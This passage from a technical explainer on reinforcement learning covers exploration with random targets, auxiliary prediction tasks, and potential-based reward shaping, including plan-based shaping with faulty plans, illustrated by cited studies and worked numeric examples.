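The random planner has a similar effect, because each target keeps the ball moving towards one neighbouring cell. If the ball needs 20 steps to cross a cell, independent motor noise moves it only about a cell and a half from its start in a whole game. In the same time it could reach 45 random targets and end up nearly seven cells away.

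This calculation assumes an open floor, constant speed and instant turns. Real mazes have walls. A rolling ball also has momentum, so random motor commands carry it further than the formula predicts. The calculation also assumes the agent can already move towards a target, which an untrained agent can't do. The benefit therefore grows as the agent learns to steer.

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists this kind of commitment among the ways to explore better. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one policy sets goals and another carries them out. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether such agents succeed because they explore better or because goals make learning easier. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through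 a maze or push blocks. The hierarchical agent's upper policy chose a position every 10 steps, and its lower policy moved the legs to reach it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

The researchers first varied how long the agent kept each goal while gathering experience and, separately, the time span over which the upper policy learned. Keeping goals for longer tended to help in three of the four tasks and made no difference in the fourth. The learning span only needed to be longer than one step.

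They then trained an ordinary agent with 30% of its training data taken from the hierarchical agent's experience. The ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth, as long as it learned from rewards summed over a few steps. Most of the hierarchy's benefit therefore came from the experience it gathered.

Random goals could supply much of that experience. In the Explore & Exploit method, one policy learned to maximise the task's reward, another learned to reach randomly chosen positions, and both learned from the shared experience. Every few steps, the program picked which policy would control the robot, choosing the goal-reaching one 20% of the time. The resulting agent matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, and it almost always did better when each policy stayed in control for several steps instead of one.

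In Explore & Exploit, the reward for reaching random goals never trained the policy that had to solve the task. Each policy had its own network, and success fell when Nachum and colleagues merged the two networks. By contrast, Mirza and colleagues used one policy and one network for both rewards in the 2020 planner experiment.

A closer match to the random planner is Random Latent Exploration, a method that Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random vector z and shows it to the agent. It then adds the following bonus to the task's reward, scaled by a constant:

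F(s, z) = φ(s) · z

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes state s. Each z makes some states rewarding and others unrewarding, so it works like a random target for a whole episode. A single policy learns to maximise the sum of both rewards.

In a 50×50 maze of four rooms with no task reward, a standard agent that explored only through randomness in its actions stayed mostly in the first room, while an agent with random bonuses spread its visits over all four. On 57 Atari video games, the agent with random bonuses scored higher overall than the standard agent, an agent with noise in its network's weights, and an agent using Burda and colleagues' bonus for unfamiliar situations. The random bonuses did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are especially sparse.

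Mahankali and colleagues ran two further tests. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced the bonus with noise that did not depend on the state, and performance fell significantly. In Venture, another game with sparse rewards, performance also fell when they hid z from the agent. So a random reward has to depend on where the agent goes, and in at least some games the agent needs to know what is being rewarded.

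### Learning to control the body

Random targets can also give the agent practice in moving accurately, as they probably did early on in tic-tac-toe.

Karkus and colleagues tested this kind of practice with a modular agent for Sokoban with pegs. It has three parts, which they trained separately:

- A controller turns an instruction to go north, south, east or west, or to stay, into motor commands.
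- A planner reads the abstract state and chooses the next instruction.
- A perception network works out the abstract state from the ball's own camera.

The controller practised on random instructions. It earned 4 points for completing one. If it took more than 120 steps, it lost 5 points and the episode ended. It also received a small penalty for rolling backwards. Some instructions sent it into a box, so it also learned to push. The planner then learned from the game's reward, minus a small penalty for each instruction.

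The researchers measured success on the hardest level with different combinations of parts, all using the same kind of controller:

| Source of instructions | Source of the abstract state | Success on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle planner | Not needed from the agent | 94.3% |
| Learned planner | The simulator | 81.8% |
| Learned planner | Learned perception network | 78.7% |

The best evidence that random practice teaches useful skills is that the controller carried out good plans 94.3% of the time, although it never received a reward for solving a puzzle. The lower scores are mostly due to the difficulty of planning, which accounts for 12.5 points of the loss, while perception accounts for about 3.

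A single network that learned everything from the ball's camera solved at most 1.5% of the hard puzzles. That comparison is weaker evidence about random instructions, because the modular agent also had a specialised planner and a perception network that learned from correct answers.

The test for success matters too. To complete an instruction, the ball had to stop near the centre of the right cell, and any box it pushed had to end up near the centre of the next one. Karkus and colleagues found that careful choices like this had a large effect. A controller rewarded for rough pushes would leave boxes askew, and they could catch on the pegs later.

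A plan can be reused with a different body, though the skills must be relearned. When the researchers replaced the ball with a four-legged robot, they trained a new controller and kept the old planner. Together, the two solved 73.7% of the hard puzzles, with the abstract state supplied and the time limit doubled.

Practicing with random targets could not teach this agent to make bad moves in the puzzle, because the planner decided when to push. In the 2020 experiment, a single policy had to learn both how to move and where to go. It could learn the same skills from random targets, but it was also learning to follow those targets.

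### Predicting random rewards

Targets may also improve the network's features. The network that produces the policy also learns W, the estimate of the reward from the current target. To predict whether the ball will reach a target in time, the network must represent the ball's position, speed and surroundings, which also matter for solving the puzzle.

Such tasks matter most when the game's own reward is sparse. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed what happens to features when an agent learns values without ever finding a reward. Let Φ be a table with a row of features for each state, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. In a simplified model with very many value predictions and fixed output weights, the features change as

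dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where I is the identity matrix. Every feature shrinks towards zero, because the correct value of every state is zero and the network can predict that without distinguishing between states. If each prediction instead concerns its own random reward, the equation becomes

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Z

where Z is a random matrix. The features now settle at (I − γP)⁻¹Z, which is not zero. For example, take a state that always leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9. Without rewards, its feature falls below 1% of its starting value after 50 units of time. With a random term of 1, it settles at 10.

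The final features also contain information about the game. Each is the value function of a random reward, so two states that lead to similar later states get similar values. The network learns which states tend to follow which, even though the rewards are meaningless.

Lyle and Rowland then added predictions of random rewards to an agent that played Atari games. The agent did well in games with sparse rewards, particularly Montezuma's Revenge, but its learning was unstable in Seaquest, where rewards are frequent. A follow-up, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), treats the instability as interference between the two tasks and adapts the method to avoid it. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) gives a reason why random rewards suit sparse games: its random reward functions have the same range as the game's reward but are zero much less often.

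Random predictions can help even when they don't involve rewards. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) made an agent predict how random features of the screen would change after random sequences of actions. On 49 Atari games and 12 three-dimensional tasks, these predictions did as well as or better than hand-designed prediction tasks.

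To isolate the effect on features, they ran a version in which the game's reward trained the policy but only the random predictions shaped the features. On Atari, this agent still outperformed one that learned its features from the game's reward, and on the three-dimensional tasks the two reached the same final performance. The improvement therefore can't come from a change in what the agent was trying to achieve.

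In a small grid world, the variety of random targets was important. Predicting one random feature worked poorly, but predicting 64 worked as well as predicting a hand-picked feature that indicated whether the agent had bumped into a wall. A random planner also provides variety because it sets many different states as targets during training.

Predictions about a random policy can also help. Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict what an agent would observe under different policies, then froze the features and used them to learn the main task. Predictions about a uniformly random policy usually led to faster learning than no pre-training. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, they gave the largest improvement of all when the network predicted the observations themselves.

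Across the four small tasks, however, policies that tried to maximise the quantities being predicted were the most consistently useful. Predictions about the main task's own policy were often the least useful, and in one case they were worse than no pre-training. Rafiee and colleagues do not explain why. Each policy also gathered the data for its own predictions, so one possibility is that a policy good at the main task visits fewer kinds of state. These results should be treated with some caution because the 30 runs for each method reused features from the same pre-training, so they do not measure how much luck in pre-training mattered.

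Researchers still count random predictions among the standard options, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two kinds. It is unclear how much feature learning contributed in Sokoban, because the agent with random targets already received the abstract state and so had less need to learn features for finding walls and boxes.

### No steady push in one direction

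Random targets can also be less harmful than wrong ones. Suppose an agent has n neighbouring states to choose from, and the planner picks each as the target with probability 1/n. An agent that ignores the target and always moves to the same neighbour will reach the target one time in n. If the reward for reaching it is c, the agent's expected reward is c/n, whichever neighbour it prefers. The targets therefore favour no direction, and even a small reward from the game can determine which way the agent learns to move.

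A wrong expert, like the corridor planner that always sends the robot to the right, gives the agent a reason to prefer that direction, and more training strengthens the preference. The errors from random targets, by contrast, tend to average out.

The averaging is not perfect, because an agent that ignores the target is more likely to move to the right cell when there are fewer exits. Its chance is one in four on an open floor and one in two in a passage with two exits, and in a dead end every move out is correct. Uniformly random targets can therefore make some places more attractive than others. They also reward the agent for moving instead of standing still, which helps in a maze but would hurt in a task that requires waiting.

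### When the agent obeys a random target

This argument applies only to an agent that ignores its targets. The agents in the planner experiment could see their targets, and an agent that sees the target can earn far more than c/n by going to it. Such an agent has a reason to go left whenever the target is on the left, even though random targets give it no reason to prefer left or right in general.

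Whether it pays to obey depends on what the detour costs in the game. Using V for the value of the game's reward, W for the value of the target reward, and b for the weight of the target reward in training, the agent gains by obeying when

b(W_obey − W_ignore) > V_ignore − V_obey

The settings of Karkus and colleagues provide an example. A target is worth 0.1 and has half weight. If it is 20 steps away and has a discount factor of 0.98, the gain from obeying is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.98²⁰, or about 0.033. Suppose the agent is solving a one-box puzzle worth 11 points, and the trip to the target and back delays the solution by 40 steps. With the game's discount factor of 0.99, the cost depends on how close the solution is:

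| Time left to the solution | Gain from obeying | Cost of the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.033 | 0.49 | Ignore |
| 30 seconds | 0.033 | 0.009 | Obey |

The two are equal at about 23 seconds. An agent with accurate values would therefore follow random targets while the solution was far off and ignore them as it got close. That would be a sensible way to explore, although it results from discounting and not from any judgement about when exploration is useful.

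However, the agent acts on its own estimates, which are poor early in training. If V is close to zero everywhere, no detour appears to leave the agent worse off, so it learns to follow every target. This is also when it most needs the practice. Later, it has to learn which targets leave it worse off, or it will keep following them all. This could explain why the tic-tac-toe agent stopped improving early, but so could a target reward that was too large for the game.

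Mahankali and colleagues expect random rewards to matter less late in training, since the task's reward stays the same while the random ones keep changing. The inequality gives a reason to doubt this when the agent can see the random reward, because obeying each new target is still worthwhile if the gain is larger than the loss. Hiding the target would prevent the agent from choosing to obey it, but the drop in performance in Venture suggests that this could also remove much of the benefit.

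### Unreachable targets and a single fixed goal

A random planner sometimes sets a target that the agent can't reach, such as a state that requires pushing a box stuck against a peg. In the planner experiment, this has little effect on the policy because the target soon expires and W learns to predict no reward for it. Random Latent Exploration also limits the effect of unreachable rewards. If the bonus is high only in places the agent can't reach, the agent misses it for one episode and then gets a new z.

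Karkus and colleagues had to handle impossible instructions more carefully because their controller lost points for failing. If an instruction pointed into a wall, the controller could complete it by staying in its cell.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that training on one difficult goal can be enough, though a fixed goal seems a worse choice than a random one because the agent may fail to reach it for most of training. Their agents had to put a lid on a box, move a block to a bin, insert a peg in a hole, or cross a spiral maze. They received a single example of the finished state and no rewards. A random policy never succeeded in hundreds of thousands of attempts at each task. The agents first succeeded after about 3,000 to 16,000 attempts on average, depending on the task.

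Before succeeding, the robot-arm agents learned to move the arm, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. They also did better than agents that practised on a range of easy and hard goals that people had chosen. Agents therefore do not need varied targets to learn skills or explore widely.

The result depends on the learning method, contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns a vector for each state and compares vectors to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Other methods with a single goal rarely succeeded. Although the agent always tried to reach the same goal, training also used its experience to teach the policy how to reach other states. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the single goal alone, performance fell.

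*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single goal can drive exploration. At first, almost every state has a vector similar to the goal's, so every place looks promising. When the agent visits a place and doesn't find the goal, training makes the vectors there less similar to the goal's, and the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. Once it finds the goal, the vectors along the successful route become more similar to the goal's, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

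To test this account, the researchers gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent then visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured to it even when it went on to reach the real goal.

The same process can work for a while with a goal that does not exist. In a simplified version of the method that stores each state's vector in a table, the agent eventually explored the whole maze, ruled out every state, and then wandered at random. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, an agent with a neural network headed towards an impossible goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of places unexplored.

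Random goals did worse than a fixed one in the simplified version. When Bastankhah and colleagues drew a new random goal vector for every episode, the places the agent had already visited did not become different enough from the original goal, and the agent often got trapped in small areas. In Mahankali and colleagues' four-room maze, by contrast, random vectors spread the agent's visits widely. The results probably differ because Random Latent Exploration uses each vector to reward the agent for going somewhere new, while the contrastive method explores by ruling places out, which works best when the goal stays the same.

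## Which added rewards change the best policy, and which cannot?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and not penalised on the rest.

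Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and reduces the problem to a row of cells. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gains it 1 point, so without discounting, it earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

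### Stuck close to the goal

An added reward can also mislead an agent without changing the best outcome. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a common navigation reward in which the agent earns 1 point if it ends the episode at the goal and otherwise loses points in proportion to its remaining distance. The goal is still the best place to end, but the agent may have to move away from it first to get around an obstacle.

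On a bent circular track, the agent settled at a point that was close to the goal in a straight line but not along the track. This is a local optimum, where every small change to the policy lowers the reward even though a very different policy would do better. When the researchers added a bonus for staying away from that point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. In a maze with many such traps, an agent with the plain distance reward did not reach the goal in any of five training runs and kept ending up in a corridor at the top.

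Their method, Sibling Rivalry, finds the traps automatically. It runs two episodes with the same start and goal, and reduces each episode's distance penalty by the distance between the two endpoints. An episode that ends 3 units from the goal loses 2 points if the endpoints are 1 unit apart, and nothing if they are 3 or more units apart. With this reward, the agent learned to reach the goal in all five runs.

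### A loop that pays more than the goal

The bicycle's problem was different, because its reward made circling better than reaching the goal. A small example shows how large a bonus must be to do this. An agent starts in cell A of a row made up of A, B, C and a goal, in that order. Entering the goal earns 10 points and ends the game. The designer adds a bonus of b points for every entry to B. The discount factor is 0.9.

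An agent that walks straight to the goal gets b on its first step and 10 points on its third:

b + 0.9² × 10 = b + 8.1

An agent that steps back and forth between A and B gets b on every second step:

b + 0.9²b + 0.9⁴b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19

Looping is better once the bonus b exceeds 1.9. With a bonus of 1, looping is worth 5.3 points and going to the goal is worth 9.1, so the best policy still ends at the goal. With a bonus of 2, looping is worth 10.5 and going to the goal is worth 10.1. Even an agent in C, one step from the goal, should then go back and loop through B, which is worth 10.5, while entering the goal is worth 10.

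The limit also depends on the discount factor γ. It is 10(1 − γ²), which falls to about 0.2 when γ is 0.99. A bonus of 1 is therefore harmless when the agent discounts heavily, but it changes the best policy when γ is 0.99.

### Rewards that cancel out

The agent can profit from the loop because it gets a bonus for entering B and loses nothing for leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can avoid this by deriving the added reward from a score for each state. The score Φ(s) is the potential of state s, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

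F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the reward r + F has the same optimal policies as r alone, a property called policy invariance.

To see why it holds, take a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the potential of the last state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. As Klassen notes, this holds for poor policies as well as optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal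 without it.

In the corridor, the designer can give B a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering B now earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, and leaving it loses 2. The agent leaves one step later, so that loss is discounted to 1.8 at the moment of entry, and the two cancel. The loop is worth nothing and the walk to the goal is worth 8.1, the same as without a bonus. A potential of 200 on B would give the same result.

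The same change would stop the bicycle from circling. If the potential rises as the bicycle gets closer to the goal, the agent loses reward when it rides away and gains reward when it rides closer. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows only which states and actions exist, any added reward not based on a potential may lead to a worse policy. With full knowledge of the task, other rewards can be safe too, such as the bonus of 1 in the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task.

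### Endings and changing potentials

The proof requires the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), to be zero. In a game that never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the game does end, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero.

Suppose the corridor also has an exit to the left of A, which ends the game without a reward. If the exit has a potential of 20, leaving through it earns 18 points, and no later step subtracts them because the game has ended. The best policy is to leave at once, since the goal is worth only 8.1.

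Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also applies to games that stop at a time limit. Without it, a potential can produce the kind of reward that trapped Trott and colleagues' agent. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the agent is better off ending near the goal even if it never arrives. Setting the final potential to zero removes the extra reward for ending nearby.

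Potentials may also change during training. In Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues' *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the background section recounts how Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The sum still cancels, because on leaving a state the agent loses the same potential it gained on arrival. This would fail if the designer used the latest potential for both states. For example, if B's potential was 2 when the agent entered and 1 when it left, the agent would keep part of its bonus.

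This result holds however the potentials change, even if the designer draws new ones at random at every step. Random potentials can make the rewards noisy and slow down learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

### Payments for reaching targets

The target rewards in Mirza and colleagues' experiment do not have this form, because no later penalty cancels them. A policy that stands still and misses every target earns no extra reward. Another policy that starts from the same state, reaches the first target after d steps and then stops earns an extra reward of cβᵈ, discounted to the start, where c is the reward for a target and β is its discount factor. Potential-based shaping would add the same total to both policies, so no choice of potential can produce these rewards. This is true even if the state includes the current target and the time left to reach it.

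These rewards can still be harmless in a particular game, as a small bonus for entering B is, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. With Karkus and colleagues' settings, when the solution was 30 seconds away, the reward for following a target outweighed the loss from the delay it caused, so the target reward changed the best choice.

Sokoban's own points for boxes come closer to this form, as if each box on a pad added 1 to the potential. But under discounting, the point for pushing a box on and the penalty for pushing it off do not cancel exactly. If the agent pushes a box off 100 steps after pushing it on, it still gains about 0.63 points, discounted to the time of the first push. The agent also keeps its points for placed boxes if time runs out before it solves the puzzle.

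Designers can reward intermediate targets safely if they build them into a potential. One of the test games that Klassen describes is a grid in which the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is a rough estimate of the steps still needed, with a minus sign:

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here n is the number of flags the agent has collected, and t is the estimated number of steps in a direct trip to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The agent can't collect a flag twice, and the rest of the sum cancels as before. A designer could build a potential from a planner's list of steps in the same way, and the best policy would then stay the same even if the plan were faulty.

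### A potential works like a set of starting values

Policy invariance concerns the best policy, and an agent may take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what a potential does in the meantime. The result applies to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The size of the move is proportional to the error:

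r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same experience. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but each of its starting values is higher by Φ(s). The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error includes γΦ(s′) because of its higher value for the next state, and −Φ(s) because of its higher value for the current one. The two learners' errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount after every step, and the second learner's values stay higher by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions in the same order and behave alike under all the usual rules for choosing actions.

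A potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which the learner gradually corrects. The best possible guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that the best actions then have an expected reward of exactly zero and all others a negative one, so the agent can recognise a mistake at once. In the corridor, the true values are 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. The table compares this potential with a reversed one, which gives 10 to A, 9 to B and 8.1 to C. It lists the total immediate reward, including the 10 points for the goal:

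| Move | True values as potential | Reversed potential |
|---|---|---|
| A into the wall | −0.81 | −1 |
| A to B | 0 | −1.9 |
| B to A | −1.71 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | −1.71 |
| C to B | −1.9 | 0 |
| C to the goal | 0 | 1.9 |

With the true values as the potential, an agent that looks only at the next reward already follows the best policy. With the reversed potential, bumping into the wall at A looks better at first than moving on. The agent has to learn that staying there loses 1 point at every step, for a total of 10, while the route to the goal loses only 1.9. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the reversed potential makes it harder to find.

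In larger games, a poor first guess can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In games without chance events, high enough starting values reduce this to polynomial time. A random potential is a set of random first guesses, so it can lead the agent into dead ends until experience corrects those guesses.

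The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, weights each action by the whole return that follows it. Potential-based shaping changes that return by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent chose in s. This adds noise to individual updates, but its average effect on them is zero. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets, on average, no useful direction from the potential, however good the potential is.

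In an actor-critic method, the potential can guide the actor while the critic is still inaccurate, but it no longer does so once the critic has learned the shaped values. The actor learns from estimates of the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of its state. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that shaping doesn't change the advantage.

Experience with robots also suggests that the gain in training speed can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards trained a simulated humanoid only marginally faster than ordinary shaping rewards, but the results depended much less on the size of the rewards.

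### Shifting a potential

Müller and Kudenko found that even the true values can fail as a potential if the agent's starting Q-values don't suit them. They trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25×25 grid. When every Q-value started at 1 or −1, the agents did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, and the best results came from starting values that ranked untried moves slightly below optimal ones.

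The reason lies in the first update. If all values start at q, an action's value rises only if its immediate reward R′, including shaping, satisfies

R′ > (1 − γ)q

When q is high, even a good move seems worse than expected after the first try, so the agent tries the others. A low q can make the agent repeat its first mistake, because the mistake looks like a success.

Designers can't easily choose the starting values of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding the constant k/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state adds k to the reward of every step between such states. The right shift is

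k = (1 − γ)q − r

where r is the task's usual reward per step. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, only the agents with this shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

When agents instead lost 1 point per step, some runs with the same rule succeeded very quickly and others not at all. With starting values of 0 and a discount factor of 0.95, the rule lowers every potential by 20, so the shift adds 20 points to the reward for any ending, including reaching the time limit. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

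The rule also worked for a neural-network agent in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The potential was the car's speed, and the agent lost 1 point per step. Agents with k = 1, which cancels this penalty, learned the best policies.

The agent can also get a penalty for making progress if the potential rises in small steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, moving from a potential of 10 to 10.1 earns 0.99 × 10.1 − 10, or −0.001. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially to make this less likely.

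### Turning advice into a potential

A person advising an agent usually has opinions about actions, such as "go right here", and may not be able to put a number on each state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any advice expressed as rewards and learns a potential Φ(s, a) from it during training, which depends on both the state and the action. They argued that the advice would not change the best policy if all potentials started at zero.

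Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in that argument. With potentials of this kind, the shaping rewards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential when the agent acts. The original proof used the starting potential Φ₀ instead. Even if Φ₀ is zero, the bias grows as the method learns, and because it differs between actions, it can change which one looks best.

The error is that once the learned potential Φ has settled, the agent receives the advice as an ordinary bonus, because the method learns Φ so that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advisor's reward on average. Nothing then prevents the agent from repeating a loop to collect the bonus.

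Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2×2 grid with an advisor that rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. When they corrected the method by adding the current potential back before choosing an action, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Repeatedly rewarding an action made its potential more and more negative, so the amount added back was lower than the one used in earlier rewards, which discouraged the action the advisor recommended. The researchers therefore propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence only the choice of actions, with a weight that fades to zero.

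### Safe rewards outside the potential form

Potential-based shaping prevents harm by adding the same total reward to every policy, but this condition is stricter than necessary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple example in which the added reward is a copy of the task's own reward. The agent earns twice as much for everything, so the best policy stays the same. Yet no potential can produce this added reward, because its total depends on what the agent does.

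ADOPS starts with any bonus and changes it only where it would reverse a preference based on the task's reward. It estimates the value of task rewards and bonuses separately. Suppose that from its current state the agent expects 5 points from the task and 1 from bonuses. One action would bring only 4.5 points from the task, but also an immediate bonus of 2 and later bonuses worth 0.5. Its total of 7 exceeds the expected 6, so the agent would choose it although it is worse for the task. ADOPS lowers the immediate bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings the total just below 6. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy but its total is below the expected total, ADOPS raises the bonus.

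Forbes and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge with Burda and colleagues' bonus for unfamiliar situations. They also tested an earlier method that lets the agent collect the bonus during the game and deducts all of it at the last step. Because of discounting, the deduction has to grow with the length of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 and games of up to 4,500 steps, it can reach about 10¹⁹ times the original bonus. The agent trained with this earlier method learned to stand still and never scored. A version that deducted each bonus one step after giving it did better, but still scored less than an agent with the unmodified bonus.

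All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus. The best version introduced the corrections gradually, because the value estimates they depend on are poor early in training. Its lead was statistically significant over 20 runs. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

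## What happens when the planner's plan is wrong?

A bad potential can't change which policy is best, but it can keep an agent from finding that policy in the time it has. If the potential comes from a faulty plan, the damage depends on how the designer treats states outside the plan and on how the agent learns. Grzes and Kudenko (2008) tested this in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* by giving agents plans with deliberate errors.

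### From a plan to a potential

In the test game, an agent collects flags in a maze of rooms and carries them to an exit. The planner uses a simplified version of the game written in STRIPS, a language that describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. For example, taking a flag requires the agent to be in the flag's room, and afterwards the agent has the flag. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. This sequence passes through abstract states, each recording the agent's room and the flags it has collected.

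The potential of a state s is the position of its abstract state z in the list:

Φ(s) = step(z)

An agent that completes the next step of the plan therefore gets a reward slightly under 1. It still has to learn how to walk from room to room, because every cell in a room has the same potential until the agent picks up another flag.

The designer must also assign a potential to the abstract states outside the plan, which are most of them. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can trap the agent. Suppose the agent has completed step 6, where the potential is 6, and the plan's next step is through a door that doesn't exist. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving to any room outside the plan earns 0.99 × 0 − 6, or −6. Staying put earns 0.99 × 6 − 6, or −0.06. In an endless game, staying forever would also add up to −6, so the best policy is unaffected. But an agent that learns one step at a time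 sees a large penalty on every way out.

Grzes and Kudenko instead give a state outside the plan the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. Leaving the plan then earns −0.06, the same as staying, so the agent can explore and rejoin the plan at a later step. If the agent can reach the same outside state from several points in the plan, that state keeps the highest potential so far, which stops its potential from constantly changing.

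### One good route or many

The maze has 13×18 cells, divided into five rooms and two halls, and contains six flags. The game ends when the agent reaches the exit, and the reward is proportional to the number of flags it has brought there. A short route leads from the start past one flag to the exit.

The first learner was SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each value using the action the agent takes next. Without shaping, it did not learn to collect more than one flag in any of ten runs. With a correct plan, it could learn to collect all six, though not in every run.

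Discounting helps explain why the agent settles for one flag. Suppose each flag is worth 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step trip with one flag is worth 82 points. A tour that collects all six flags is worth less if it takes more than about 198 steps. An agent that has only just found the other flags will usually take a much longer route, so the short trip looks better.

Grzes and Kudenko also tried guiding the agent along many good routes. They solved the simplified game from all 448 abstract states and used the value of each state as its potential. Wherever the agent was, several routes led to higher potentials. With SARSA, this worked much worse than a single plan. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent entered 202 different abstract states, compared with 106 under the single plan. It practised so many routes that it was still slow on all the long ones when the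 short trip to one flag began to bring reward.

The true value of each state is the best possible potential, but these values were for whole rooms and didn't help the agent cross a room. The agent had to learn that by practice, and it had far less to practise with a single route.

The second learner, DynaQ, also builds a model of what each action does and uses it to simulate steps between real moves. Once it has found a valuable state, it can update its value estimates along a route to that state without taking the route again. DynaQ collected an average of 5.4 flags without shaping, and with the plan it collected all six in each of the ten runs.

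### Four kinds of error

Grzes and Kudenko then tested both learners with four kinds of faulty plan:

| Error in the plan | Result with SARSA | Result with DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| Needlessly long, because it misses a real door | No apparent harm | No apparent harm |
| Impossible step through a door that doesn't exist | Learning failed | Close to the best policy |
| Missing goal, because it leaves out one flag | No better than the plan | Better than the plan |
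| Poor order, which makes the tour longer | No better than the plan | Better only if each flag also raised the potential |

In the first case, the planner had no information about a door between rooms E and B, so its route between them led through two other areas. An agent that found the door moved from a potential of 6 to one of 9. This earned it 2.91 points instead of a little under 1, so the shaping reward encouraged the shortcut.

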